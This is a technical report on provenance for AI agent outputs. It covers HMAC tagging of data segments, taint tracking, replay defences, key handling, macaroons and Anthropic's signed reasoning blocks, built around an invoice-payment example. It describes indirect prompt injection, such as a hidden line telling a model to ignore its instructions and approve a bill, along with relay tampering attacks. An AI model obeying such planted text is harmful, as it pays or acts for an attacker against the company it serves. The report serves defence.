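# Provenance for AI model outputs across trust boundaries: HMAC signing and in-process taint tracking

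## Where model outputs cross trust boundaries

Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from and what it was derived from. For an AI model's output, this record helps a later program decide whether it may act on the text, for example by sending an email, deleting a file or paying a bill. People used to read a language model's answers and judge them for themselves, but now companies connect models to mailboxes, databases and payment systems, and much of what a model writes goes straight into another program. On the way, it may cross a trust boundary, a point where data passes between components that do not rely on each other to behave correctly.

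Engineers have two main methods for keeping provenance attached to text. The first uses a secret key to compute a short value, called a tag, from the text and its provenance label. A recipient with the same key can then check whether the text or label has changed, even after both have passed through untrusted systems. The standard way to compute the tag is HMAC, a message authentication code built from a hash function. The second method, taint tracking, keeps labels in the memory of one running program and copies them onto whatever the program computes from labelled data. Both methods come from computer security and are much older than language models.

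### Agents and their tools

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as an AI model that works on a user's behalf by calling tools in a loop. A tool is an ordinary function, such as a mailbox search or a file write. The user states a task in plain language. The model then writes the name of a tool and its arguments, and the program around the model runs the tool and appends the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next call or a final answer. A request to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise them and save the summary might take a search, several retrievals and a write to disk. The model only produces text, and the program turns some of that text into actions on the mailbox and the disk.

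*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026), a survey of 128 papers, divides tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something in the outside world. Many agents also have memory that persists between sessions, and larger systems split a job between several agents, with one planning and others carrying out the steps. Each added tool, memory or agent creates another place where text from one component becomes the input of another.

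Much of this traffic now runs over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for tool calls that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An AI application runs one or more clients, each communicating with a server that offers tools. To use a tool, the client sends a request with the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result. The version of 28 July 2026 dropped the long-lived session between client and server. Each request is now independent, and a server that needs to keep state between calls issues an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. MCP's main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). One agent can therefore easily use tools from several organisations in a single task.

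### Instructions and data in one stream

Engineers have had to separate commands from content in older systems, sometimes at great expense. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) gives the telephone network as an example. Control signals shared a channel with callers' voices, so a whistle could pass for a command until AT&T redesigned its switches to carry the two separately. Parameterised queries provide a similar separation in databases, because the database engine never interprets a user's input as part of the command.

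Language models don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data. The operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), records in memory and tool output all enter the model as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Developers mark each part with its role, such as "user" or "tool". These markers influence the model's prediction of the next token, but they can't guarantee that the model treats each part according to its role. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they eliminated SQL injection.

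The most important attack here is indirect prompt injection. Someone with no access to the AI system writes text that the system will later process, and the model treats part of that text as an instruction. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds a hidden line telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply.

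Role markers fail because models judge who wrote a text more by its style and what it says about its source than by the marker. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) showed this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* by training classifiers on models' internal activations to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text. In 1,000 attempts to make a web-summarising agent send out a private file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command registered least strongly as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. Simply stating that the command came from the user contributed much to this score. Templates with such a statement made up 24% of those tested but all of the top 5% by score. The classifiers covered four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in larger systems is unknown.

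It is hard to measure how often agents obey planted text. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, ran 14,294 trials on 29 model endpoints, in which text in the agent's memory pressed it to delete files. The average rate of deletion calls was 1.21%, 12.9% or 20.2%, depending on which calls the scoring rule counted. The case for checking outside the model doesn't depend on the exact rate, because a model cannot verify a document's claim of authority from the text alone. Whoever writes the document chooses its words, so "Approved by the finance director" reads the same whether the finance director or a stranger wrote it. An attacker who can only write content does not control the operator's side of the system, including any check that ordinary code performs outside the model.

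Agents need to follow some outside instructions to be useful, so a blanket rule against following instructions in retrieved text would not solve the problem. A tool's documentation, for example, is outside text that contains instructions for the agent. An agent summarising a software issue may also be right to read a second issue that the first one mentions. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish this kind of change in an agent's behaviour from an attack by the provenance of the text that caused it and by how far the change goes. They add that current agents have poor means of establishing provenance.

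### An invoice on its way to payment

Suppose a company handles supplier invoices with three components. On host A, a reader agent opens incoming email, calls a tool to extract the text of an attached invoice, and writes a payment request with the supplier's name, the amount and a bank account number. A relay then carries the request to host B. The relay could be a message queue, a coordinating agent, an outside integration service or anything else that handles the data between the component that made it and the component that checks it. On host B, a payment service receives the request and must decide whether to pay.

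Data crosses a trust boundary when the email arrives, since anyone who knows the address can send one. It crosses again when the request leaves host A for the relay, and again when it reaches host B. The extracted invoice text and the agent's payment request are separate segments, which are units of data with their own labels. In taint tracking, the extraction tool is the source, where labelled data enters, and the payment call is the sink, the sensitive operation where the label must be checked.

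An attacker might hide a line in the invoice that tells the reader agent to mark the bill as already approved. The attack may also work without any instruction, if the invoice looks normal but lists the attacker's bank account and nobody compares that account with the supplier's real one. Kim and colleagues treat this as a separate route of attack, malicious data injection, and their examples include attacker-supplied values for financial parameters. A filter that searches for suspicious commands would miss such an invoice, so the account number's origin is a better guide to whether it can be trusted than its wording.

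Host B cannot refuse everything that began as an email, because every genuine invoice began that way too. It must be able to identify which values came from outside so that it can apply extra checks to them, such as requiring a match with the account on file or a decision by a named employee. A promotion is an authorised and logged decision to treat one untrusted value as trusted.

In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) built a test system with much the same structure. A worker agent extracts text from an email and relays it to a coordinating agent, which can call tools that send mail or export secrets. Without a defence, the coordinating agent cannot distinguish the outsider's text from ordinary intermediate output.

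### What host B needs to know

Three separate questions arise about the text that reaches the payment service.

- Has anyone altered it? The relay may have changed the account number after the reader agent wrote it.
- Who issued it? A request can arrive intact and still never have come from host A.
- What does it derive from? The reader agent on host A may have written every character, and nobody may have touched the request since, while the account number still came from a stranger's email.

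An HMAC tag shows that a holder of the secret key produced a segment and that nobody without the key has changed it since. A taint label marks data that an untrusted source supplied or influenced.

A tag narrows the issuer only to the group that shares the key. If hosts A and B both hold it, either could have produced the tag. A single taint label is also coarse, because it does not list the payment request's lineage, which is everything the request depends on, directly or through intermediate steps. Once a label leaves the program that created it on host A, the relay can rewrite it along with the rest of the data, unless a tag covers the label too.

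*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, similarly separates how a system produces a provenance record from how it protects the record against modification. It finds little reporting of protected records in the field. It also distinguishes what influenced an outcome from what supports it. For example, a false entry in memory can cause a payment without justifying it. Both methods in this report deal with influence and custody, and even a perfect record of either does not show whether the company owes the money.

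MCP does not currently fill the gap. According to its documentation, MCP "does not dictate" how applications manage the context they receive. The draft tool specification lets a result carry annotations for audience, priority and modification time, but none of these standard fields records origin or trust. Tools can also carry hints, such as that a tool only reads data or that it reaches outside systems, but clients must treat these hints as untrusted unless the server is trusted. A March 2026 post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) listed five open proposals for further labels, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. Whether labels belong on tool results as well as tool definitions was still under discussion. The post advises developers to rely on deterministic controls for hard guarantees, because a server can describe a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files.

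### Three attackers

The value of a tag or a label depends on who is trying to defeat it.

An **outsider** is an attacker who controls only content. They can send the company an invoice with any text in it, but have no key, no account on either host and no access to the system prompt. Kim and colleagues call this the most constrained position for an attacker, and a highly realistic one.

A **compromised relay** sits on the path between the hosts. It can read, change, or drop traffic, or resend an old request as new (a replay). It can also replace a request's label with a genuine one from unrelated data. It does not have the key. Kim and colleagues consider attackers inside an agent system less practical than outsiders, which is fair if the attacker has to break into a server. But when the relay is itself an agent, a successful prompt injection may be enough to make it behave this way. Yocam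 and colleagues accordingly assume that the attacker controls every agent in the pipeline, and they trust the code around the agents.

An **authorised user** writes through the normal path. This could be an employee with permission to submit payment requests, or a program that acts with that employee's credentials. The system correctly tags what this user writes, so every check on the tag succeeds. In Leong's sandbox trials, a checker outside the model rejected all 750 records that were forged, tampered with, replayed or unsigned, but a party with a valid permission still induced deletions within the scope of that permission in 31 of 42 trials. A stronger tag would not have prevented these deletions, because they required no forgery. The 750 rejections warrant some caution, since the checks are deterministic by design and Leong presents the result as a test of correct function, with no claim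 about attackers who adapt.

### The trusted computing base

Any guarantee against these attackers holds only while certain components, called the trusted computing base, behave correctly. In conventional systems these include processor features and the operating system's kernel, which do the same thing every time. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of the no-execute bit, a hardware setting that stops a processor from running data as code. Nobody would build on one that worked only most of the time. If a defence depends on a language model noticing an attack, the model is part of the trusted computing base, and an attacker can search for the inputs that even a 99% accurate check gets wrong.

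For the invoice, a sound design therefore leaves both the relay and the reader agent's model outside the trusted computing base. On host A, the trusted base contains the code that runs the extraction tool and labels the result, and the storage that holds the key. On host B, it contains the check that runs before the payment call and a second copy of the key. Trusted code that every tool call and message must pass through is called a mediation layer.

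Yocam and colleagues state the conditions for their own version of such a layer, and nearly the same conditions apply to the invoice. The key must never leave the layer, and the list of tools whose output counts as untrusted must be complete. Every payment must go through the check, and the layer must record everything each request depends on. An ordinary oversight can break the guarantee even when the cryptography works. If an engineer installs a second extraction tool and forgets to list it, host A will label a stranger's text as trusted and attach a valid tag to that wrong label.

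The check also needs well-defined values to inspect, such as separate fields for the amount and the account in a payment call. If an agent instead pays by operating a bank's website, the layer can inspect only clicks and keystrokes, and Christodorescu and colleagues warn that rules written at that level are brittle.

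## Signing a data segment with a message authentication code

Host B needs to know whether the payment request and its label are the ones that host A produced. Host A uses a shared key to compute one tag over both, and host B recomputes the tag with the same key and compares it with the one it received. Engineers often call this signing, although it doesn't use a digital signature, which is made with a private key and which anyone can check with the matching public key.

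### How HMAC computes a tag

HMAC starts from a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. A good hash function makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same output. It has no key of its own, so a bare hash would not protect the invoice: the relay could change the account number and hash the new text. Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, the internet specification also known as RFC 2104, define the tag for a key K and a message M as

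HMAC(K, M) = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ M))

H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The symbol ⊕ (exclusive or) compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. SHA-256, a common choice for H, reads data in blocks of 64 bytes and outputs 32 bytes. With SHA-256, the steps are:

1. Add zero bytes to the end of the key until it fills one 64-byte block. The result is K₀. (If the key is longer than a block, hash it first.)
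2. Combine K₀ with the inner pad, ipad, which is the byte 0x36 repeated 64 times, using ⊕.
3. Append the message and hash the whole string. The result is the inner hash.
4. Combine K₀ with the outer pad, opad, which is the byte 0x5C repeated 64 times, using ⊕.
5. Append the inner hash and hash again. The 32-byte output is the tag.

Bellare, Canetti and Krawczyk introduced HMAC in *Keying Hash Functions for Message Authentication* (1996), a year before they published RFC 2104, but the paper prints the two pad bytes the other way round. Software follows RFC 2104, so other systems would reject tags from an implementation with the bytes swapped.

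HMAC's second hash fixes a serious flaw in the simpler design of hashing the key followed by the message. SHA-256 processes its input block by block and outputs its internal state after the last block, so anyone who sees the output can continue hashing from that state. With the simpler design, a relay could add text to the end of a genuine request and compute a valid tag for the longer version without knowing the key. HMAC's outer hash prevents this by hiding the inner hash's final state.

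Putting the key after the message has a different weakness. If an attacker finds two messages with the same ordinary hash, both messages will have the same tag under every key. The attacker can search for such a pair offline, on many machines at once, without contacting the key holder.

### What the guarantee covers

Bellare and colleagues define the security of a message authentication code in terms of an attacker who chooses messages one at a time and receives the correct tag for each. The attacker wins by producing a valid tag for any other message. The code is secure if no attacker with a given amount of computing time and a given number of messages has more than a tiny probability of winning.

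This definition suits agents because an outsider can choose text that host A will tag, by emailing an invoice. Even if the outsider works with the relay and collects thousands of these tags, neither can use them to tag a request that host A never produced.

The 1996 proof starts with NMAC, a variant of HMAC with two independent keys. To forge an NMAC tag, an attacker must either find two messages with the same inner hash under a secret key or forge the outer step, which processes a single block. If the chance of the first is at most ε_F and of the second at most ε_f, the chance of a forgery is at most ε_F + ε_f. HMAC derives both keys from one using the pads, so the proof extends to HMAC only if an attacker cannot distinguish the derived keys from random ones.

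Attacks on MD5 and SHA-1, two older hash functions, later undermined the assumption about the inner hash. Bellare's *New Proofs for NMAC and HMAC* (2006) instead assumes only that the hash function's compression function, the step repeated for each block, gives outputs that look random to anyone without the key. No attack known at the time had broken that property, which helps explain why HMAC held up even with hash functions that had otherwise failed.

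The guarantee does not protect the payment service from disclosure or replay. HMAC does not encrypt anything, so the relay can still read the account number. The guarantee rules out only forged new messages, so the relay can also resend last week's genuine request. Host A can prevent replay only by choosing carefully what goes into the message.

### Guessing a tag

An attacker without the key can always guess. If a tag has λ bits and the attacker tries N different values for one message, the chance that one of them is right is N / 2^λ. For a million attempts:

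- With a 32-bit tag, the chance is 1,000,000 / 4,294,967,296, or about 1 in 4,300.
- With a 256-bit tag, it is 1,000,000 / 2²⁵⁶, or about 8.6 × 10⁻⁷².

At a thousand attempts a second, an attacker could make a million attempts in about 17 minutes and try every possible 32-bit tag in 50 days. Some applications save space by keeping only the first part of HMAC's output as the tag. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, allow tags as short as 32 bits but ask for a careful risk analysis below 64. They also require a system with shortened tags to stop using a key after a set number of failed checks. For a 64-bit tag and an acceptable forgery chance of 2⁻⁴⁰, that number is 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Krawczyk and colleagues recommended at least 80 bits and at least half of the hash output. A payment request or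 tool result is usually long enough that a full 32-byte tag adds little to its size, so an agent system has no good reason to shorten the tag.

Against a full-length tag, a better attack than guessing is to collect tags until two messages share an inner hash, then use that collision to build a forgery. This takes roughly 2¹²⁸ computations for SHA-256, so the NIST draft rates HMAC-SHA-256's strength against forgery at 128 bits. Even for MD5, whose output is half as long, Bellare and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need to watch a 1 Gbit/s link for 250,000 years without the key changing. In practice, an attacker is much more likely to steal the key or exploit something that the tag doesn't cover.

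### Choosing the fields

If the tag covered only the invoice's text, the relay could change everything around it. The table lists eight fields that host A can include in the tagged segment and, for each, what a relay could do if the tag didn't cover it.

| Field | Value for the invoice | Attack if the tag leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Supplier, amount and account number | The relay puts in its own account number. |
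| Source | Emailed invoice, read by the extraction tool on host A | The relay presents a stranger's text as an entry from the company's supplier database. |
| Trust label | Untrusted | The relay changes the label to "trusted" (relabelling). |
| Session | The task that handles this email | The relay brings in a genuine segment from another task, such as the approval of a different bill. |
| Recipient | Payment service on host B | The relay delivers a request meant for a test system to the live payment service. |
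| Time | Issue and expiry times | The relay holds the request and delivers it after the company has cancelled the order. |
| Sequence number | 1207 | The relay delivers the request twice before it expires, and host B pays twice. |
| Key identifier | Host A's current key | Host B tries every key it holds, so a tag made with a key stolen from a minor service passes as host A's. |

The key identifier differs slightly from the other fields because if the relay changes it, host B normally picks the wrong key and the check fails anyway. Host B uses the identifier mainly to select the single key to try, and should also have a list of the issuer and purposes assigned to each key.

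Published designs sign different subsets of these fields. In Leong's memory store, the tag covers a record's content, its writer and a counter. In *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), a defence for agents with persistent memory, the tag covers the content, session and time. Neither tag covers a trust label, so a valid tag can show that a record came through the normal path but not that its text came from a stranger's email.

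Fields that suit a message may not suit a stored record. An agent writes a memory in one session to read it in another, so the reader cannot require the sessions to match, but it can still check where the record belongs. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) describes signatures for embedding stores, which are databases of numerical representations of text. By default, the signature does not cover a record identifier, so an attacker can copy a vector, its source text and its signature to another record, and the signature will still verify. The specification reserves optional fields for the collection, record and customer to prevent this.

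Host B must also compare each field with the value it expects. A recipient field is useless if the payment service never checks that the field contains its own name. Likewise, the time field in *VectorSmuggle* does not stop anyone from presenting an old record, because *VectorSmuggle* treats the field as informational.

### Encoding the fields

Host A has to turn the fields into one string of bytes before it can compute the tag. If it joins them end to end, "pay 10" followed by "0" gives the same bytes as "pay 100" followed by an empty field. HMAC receives only the bytes, so the same tag is valid for both.

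The relay could exploit this to change the invoice amount. Suppose the amount is 10 and the next field, the invoice number, is 0345. Joined together, they give 100345, as would an amount of 100 and an invoice number of 345. If the relay moves the boundary by one character, the tag still verifies and host B pays ten times as much.

One remedy is to write each field's length in front of it. The fields "pay 10" and "0" become `6:pay 10` and `1:0`, while "pay 100" and an empty field become `7:pay 100` and `0:`. The joined strings now differ, and a reader can recover the fields in only one way. Using fixed-length fields also works.

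*PACE* (2026), a design that uses provenance to decide which tool calls an agent may make, lists a length-delimited encoding among its security assumptions. Leong also assumes an unambiguous encoding but did not verify it. Sharma's formula joins the content, session identifier and timestamp directly, so a literal implementation would be safe only if the identifier and timestamp each had a fixed length. In its draft, NIST asked reviewers whether to approve TupleHash, a hash function designed for lists of separate strings, which would encode the strings unambiguously so that the application would not have to.

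A harmless formatting change can cause the opposite problem by making a valid tag fail. Many services exchange data as JSON, a text format in which field order and the spaces between fields carry no meaning. A relay that reads a request and writes it out again may change both. Host A can avoid this by sending the tagged bytes as an opaque block, which host B checks before parsing the contents.

If relays must be able to reformat the data, both hosts can instead reduce it to an agreed standard form before computing the tag. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) does this for model responses that pass through an intermediary. Its standard form keeps the tool calls, with their names, arguments and order, and the reason the model stopped. The scheme rejected no honest traffic under the kinds of reformatting the researchers tried. It does not protect the ordinary prose in a response, which would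 be dangerous for an agent that runs code found in that prose.

### Stopping replays

A sequence number helps only if host B keeps track of which numbers it has accepted. Leong's memory store accepts a record only if its counter equals the next expected value. The permission tokens in the same study instead each have a random identifier and an expiry time, and the checker rejects any identifier it has processed before. The checker rejected all 452 replayed tokens in Leong's test, but the test ran within one process and did not cover a restart.

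If host B keeps the list of used identifiers only in memory, a restart erases it, so the relay could wait for a restart and then deliver the same payment request again. If a company runs two copies of the payment service with separate lists, each copy might accept the request once. Host B therefore needs a list that survives restarts and that all copies share, and it must mark a request as used before it pays. *PACE* specifies durable records and single-use tokens for this reason, but its evaluated prototype runs in one process and doesn't include them.

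Expiry times keep the list short, since host B can delete an identifier once the request has expired. They also make the system depend on accurate clocks. Leong's own attack tests showed that a timestamp in the future could pass the check, and Leong then fixed this. Host B should allow for a small difference between clocks and reject any request dated further in the future than that.

Sequence numbers can also reveal missing or reordered data. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes a log in which each entry's tag covers a sequence number, the entry and the previous entry's tag. Its checker detected all 500 tampering attempts, which included editing, deleting and swapping entries. Like Leong's 750 rejections, this result mainly shows that the code works. The deletion test removed an entry from the middle of the log. If an attacker removes the newest entries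 instead, the remaining chain is shorter but still valid, and the reader will notice only if they know from another source how long it should be.

### Checking the tag

Host B must compare the two tags in constant time, so that the comparison takes equally long wherever they differ. An ordinary comparison stops at the first wrong byte, so an attacker who can measure response times precisely enough could try all 256 values for the first byte, keep the one that takes slightly longer, and move on to the next. A 32-byte tag requires at most 8,192 different guesses, although each may need many repetitions to separate the timing difference from network noise. Standard cryptographic libraries include a comparison function that always examines every byte.

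Host B also needs a rule for data that has no tag. If it continues despite a missing tag, the relay can delete the tag and change any of the data. A payment service should refuse an untagged request just as it refuses one with a wrong tag. A service that only reads documents could accept untagged text if it labels the text as untrusted.

Sharma tested strict rejection on 15 simulated company knowledge bases, where an attacker could write directly to the agent's memory but did not have the key. The attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach their goal, fell from 93–100% to 0%, including for attacks written to get past keyword and anomaly filters. Sharma also claims to prove that no fixed filter can guarantee safety by looking at content alone, but the proof covers only filters that admit text above some score. It still supports the point that a fluent false memory can look just like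 a true one. Strict rejection would still admit a false record from an authorised user.

### Summaries and paraphrases

A tag is valid only for the exact bytes it was computed from. If the reader agent's model condenses a three-page invoice into two sentences, the summary has no tag, even if it is accurate. Host B can't use the invoice's tag to check the summary either, because HMAC doesn't measure whether two texts mean the same thing. Translating the invoice or correcting a typo in it has the same effect.

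A trusted component therefore has to issue a new tag for each text a model writes. In the invoice system, the mediation layer on host A does this. The layer cannot check whether the summary is faithful, but it can identify which segments it gave the model. If any of them was untrusted, the layer should label the summary untrusted too, and the new tag should cover that label. Changing the label to "trusted" would require a promotion.

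The model must not be able to request a tag with a label of its choice. Otherwise a line hidden in the invoice could make the model write "approved by the finance director" and request a trusted label, and host B would receive a false statement with a valid tag. HMAC cannot determine the right label for a new text, so the layer has to use taint tracking to follow what went into the text.

### Who can hold the key

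Checking an HMAC tag requires the same key as making one, so anyone who can verify a tag can also forge one. The evaluation of *Modelstamp* (2026), a tool that checks machine-learning files before a program loads them, shows that someone with the shared secret could replace the evidence about a file and give the replacement a valid tag.

Hosts A and B share the key, so a tag can't prove to a third party which of them made a request. Suppose host A belongs to a partner company that later denies requesting a payment. The owner of host B can show a court the request and its tag, but host B could have computed the tag itself. A digital signature would show who made the request, provided nobody had stolen the partner's private key.

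A system with several services can give every service the same key. This is easy to set up, but an attacker who breaks into the least secure service can then forge messages from all the others. Giving each pair of services its own key limits the damage from a theft to the pairs that include the compromised service. However, this requires n(n − 1)/2 keys for n services, which grows quickly.

| Arrangement | Secret keys for 10 services | Secret keys for 50 services | Who else can forge a message from host A | Can a third party check it? |
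|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared key | 1 | 1 | Every other service | No |
| Pairwise keys | 45 | 1,225 | Only the service at the other end | No |
| Digital signatures | 10 | 50 | Nobody | Yes |

If hosts A and B use one pairwise key in both directions, the relay can send host A's own message back to it as though host B had written it. The recipient field prevents this if host A checks it. Using a separate key for each direction also works but doubles the number of keys, to 90 for 10 services and 2,450 for 50.

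For agents, the more awkward limit is that host A must know who will check the segment before it can choose a pairwise key. An agent may store a tool result today and send it next month to a service that did not exist when host A made the tag. Host A could send everything through a central service that shares a key with each party and replaces the tags, but that service could then forge messages from anyone. With digital signatures, host A signs once and any later recipient can check the result with host A's public key. Recipients must still obtain the right public key, and signatures take longer to compute. *Modelstamp* suggests that projects that need signatures connect to an existing signing system such as Sigstore before considering building their own.

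HMAC therefore fits best where the same organisation runs both ends, or where two services have a fixed connection and neither will need to prove anything to an outsider. Giving keys to as few components as possible also helps. In the *PACE* design, one key protects the log and another protects permission tokens, and the components that assemble the evidence for a decision hold neither. Separate keys also stop an attacker from presenting a valid log entry as a permission. The NIST draft requires that a key for message authentication have no other use and be at least 128 bits long.

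### Replacing a key

Krawczyk and colleagues recommend replacing keys periodically but give no interval, because no known attack provides a basis for choosing one. Regular replacement limits how much an attacker can do with a key that leaks unnoticed.

Services can't all change keys at once, so the old and new keys must overlap. *VectorSmuggle* describes a procedure for public-key signatures that also works for HMAC with small changes. The operator creates a new key with a new identifier and gives it to every service that checks tags. Host A starts tagging with the new key only after they all have it. Host B still accepts the old key for data already in transit, and the operator removes that key when the overlap ends. Messages with short expiry times might need an overlap of only a few minutes.

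Key changes are harder to handle for stored records, because once the operator removes the old key, nobody can check the tags on anything that host A stored before the change. Sharma accepts this loss in *SMSR*, where a new key invalidates every earlier memory. An agent would then lose months of notes about suppliers each time the company changed the key as its security policy required.

The alternative is to re-tag the records. A trusted component checks each record's old tag and, if it is valid, issues a tag under the new key. If the component tagged records without checking them first, it would give any forgery in the store a valid tag. The component should also preserve each record's original time and source, so that a two-year-old memory does not look new.

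Keeping the old key just for checking is less safe with HMAC than with digital signatures, because an HMAC key can also produce tags, while a public key can only check signatures. Anyone who steals the old HMAC key can forge a record with any date. If the company learns that a key has leaked, it can no longer rely on that key's tags, even on records from before the leak. It would need separate evidence, such as a backup or a log that the thief couldn't reach, to tell genuine records from forged ones.

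Krawczyk and colleagues point out in RFC 2104 that breaking an authentication method does no harm to information it authenticated in the past, whereas breaking an encryption method exposes old secrets. This is true of a payment request that host B checked and acted on last year, but not of a memory that an agent stored last year and will check again tomorrow.

### Restrictions that a holder can add

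So far, only a service with the shared key could make a valid tag. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a way for an intermediary without that key to add to a tagged message. A macaroon is a token that lets its holder make certain requests to one service, called the target. It contains a list of restrictions, called caveats, and a single tag that protects the whole list.

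Suppose the payment service on host B issues a macaroon to a coordinating agent. It picks a random identifier for the token and computes a first tag with a root key that only it knows:

T₀ = HMAC(root key, identifier)

The coordinating agent wants a second agent to pay small bills only. It adds the caveat "amount at most 500" and computes a new tag, with the old tag as the key:

T₁ = HMAC(T₀, "amount at most 500")

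It then passes on the identifier, the caveat and T₁, but not T₀. The second agent can add another caveat in the same way, such as "before 5 pm today", using T₁ as the key. Neither agent needs to contact the payment service to create a narrower token. The second agent cannot remove the limit of 500, because that would require T₀, and recovering T₀ from T₁ would mean breaking HMAC. When a request arrives, the payment service recomputes the chain from its root key and checks that the request meets every caveat.

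The restriction binds only those who never had the wider token. The coordinating agent still holds T₀ and can present the original macaroon, which has no limit on the amount. Anyone who copied that token in transit can do the same, because a macaroon is a bearer credential, which works for whoever presents it. Caveats can reduce this risk by tying a token to one network address or a short period, or by requiring fresh proof from another service, such as a login check. To bind the first holder too, the issuer must add these caveats before issuing the token.

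A caveat can carry a taint label such as "derived from an outside email", and no later holder can remove it. However, an intermediary that receives the token without the label can leave it off, so host A must add the label before the relay receives anything.

As with any HMAC, verifying a macaroon requires the secret key. Only the target service knows this root key, so no other service along the way can verify the token. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that removes this limit. They acknowledge that the only advantages of ordinary macaroons over older certificate systems are efficiency and ease of adoption.

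## Signed reasoning, conversation history and tool results

Developers can attach a tag or signature to almost anything that a model or tool produces. In the invoice system, this could be the reader agent's reasoning, its earlier messages, a record of what the extraction tool did, or the instruction to pay. How much a recipient can learn from the tag or signature depends on who computes it, who carries the data afterwards and who checks it.

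| Segment | Who signs | Who carries | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's reasoning | The model's provider | The customer's program | The provider |
| Conversation history (proposed) | The model's provider | The customer's program | The provider |
| A record of a tool call | The program that runs the tool | The same program, while the model passes on an identifier | The same program |
| An instruction that an agent derives from an earlier one | The agent | The tool call's metadata | A checker in front of each tool |

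### Reasoning blocks

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's application programming interface (API) returns Claude's reasoning in separate "thinking blocks". According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, each block has a readable field, which contains a summary or is empty, and a signature field, which contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer's program stores the block and sends it back with the next request. Anthropic's service then decrypts the reasoning, verifies that Claude generated it and passes it back to the model.

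Returning Claude's earlier reasoning matters most when Claude calls a tool, because it stops partway through a response to wait for the result and must then continue from that reasoning. Without a signature check, the customer's program, or anyone able to write to its storage, could send back invented reasoning.

In its documentation, Anthropic tells developers to treat the signature field as opaque and doesn't name the algorithm. Anthropic both makes and checks the signatures, so a method with a secret key, such as HMAC, would be enough, but nothing published shows whether Anthropic uses one. Customers have no key for checking a block. If host A forwarded a thinking block with its payment request, host B could not verify it, so host A would still need to add its own tag to the request. The signature also doesn't show what influenced the reasoning. If Claude reads a malicious invoice and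 decides to pay it, the resulting block still has a valid signature.

### The failure of 23 January 2026

Amazon and Google also offer Claude on their cloud platforms, and AWS's *Thinking encryption* describes the same signature field and check for Amazon Bedrock. In its October 2025 documentation, Anthropic stated that signatures from one platform would work on another. A company could therefore start a conversation on one platform and continue it on another.

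Anthropic's public incident report, *Elevated errors* (2026), describes errors about invalid signatures in thinking blocks on 23 January 2026. Anthropic announced at 05:09 UTC that it had identified the issue. At 05:22 it advised customers not to mix traffic between Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and its own API, and added that each platform worked normally by itself. It reported a fix at 07:32 and closed the incident at 07:47.

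The report gives no cause. The advice suggests that the platforms temporarily could not verify each other's signatures, perhaps because their keys or formats differed, but that is a guess. The report contains no evidence of forgery. The check was rejecting genuine reasoning, so an agent that depended on moving between platforms could not continue.

Anthropic warned that, even after the fix, responses generated between 00:00 and 08:00 UTC could cause errors if a customer later sent them to a different platform. An agent that saved a long task during those hours and resumed it on another platform the next day could have failed well after the incident was over. Stored memory records have the same problem after a key change.

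### Binding a block to one conversation

A block that Claude generated may not belong in the conversation where the service receives it. In its documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic described the signature as a cryptographic token that verifies that Claude generated the block. It made the same claim in the October 2025 version. In both of these early versions, Anthropic told customers to return consecutive blocks unmodified and in order, but didn't state whether the service would accept a block after someone had changed the system prompt or an earlier message.

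For newer models, Anthropic's current developer guide, *preserved thinking*, requires the system prompt, the set of tools, and every message before a thinking block to stay the same. Each thinking block also records the one before it, so a developer can remove blocks from the start of the history but not from the middle. If a message links to an image or document, the check covers the file's bytes and ignores the web address, so the link can change as long as the file stays the same.

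Suppose the reader agent reasons under a system prompt that forbids payments to unknown accounts. If someone deletes that rule and sends the old reasoning back under the new prompt, the service will detect the change. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* distinguishes this error from simpler ones, and the table also lists two cases in which the API continues without the reasoning block.

| Problem | What the API does |
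|---|---|
| Someone edited or removed a thinking block in the latest assistant message | Rejects the request because these blocks cannot change |
| The signature is truncated, altered or empty | Rejects the request because the signature is invalid |
| The block is genuine, but something before it has changed | Rejects the request because the block belongs to a different conversation, or drops the block if the developer chose that option |
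| The block comes from a model whose reasoning the current model can't read | Drops the block and continues |
| The block comes from an unrelated customer account (on some models) | Drops the block and continues |

The conversation check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help article for customers. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies by default only to accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic's *Release notes* advise developers to check, before switching to either 5.2 model, whether their code edits earlier messages.

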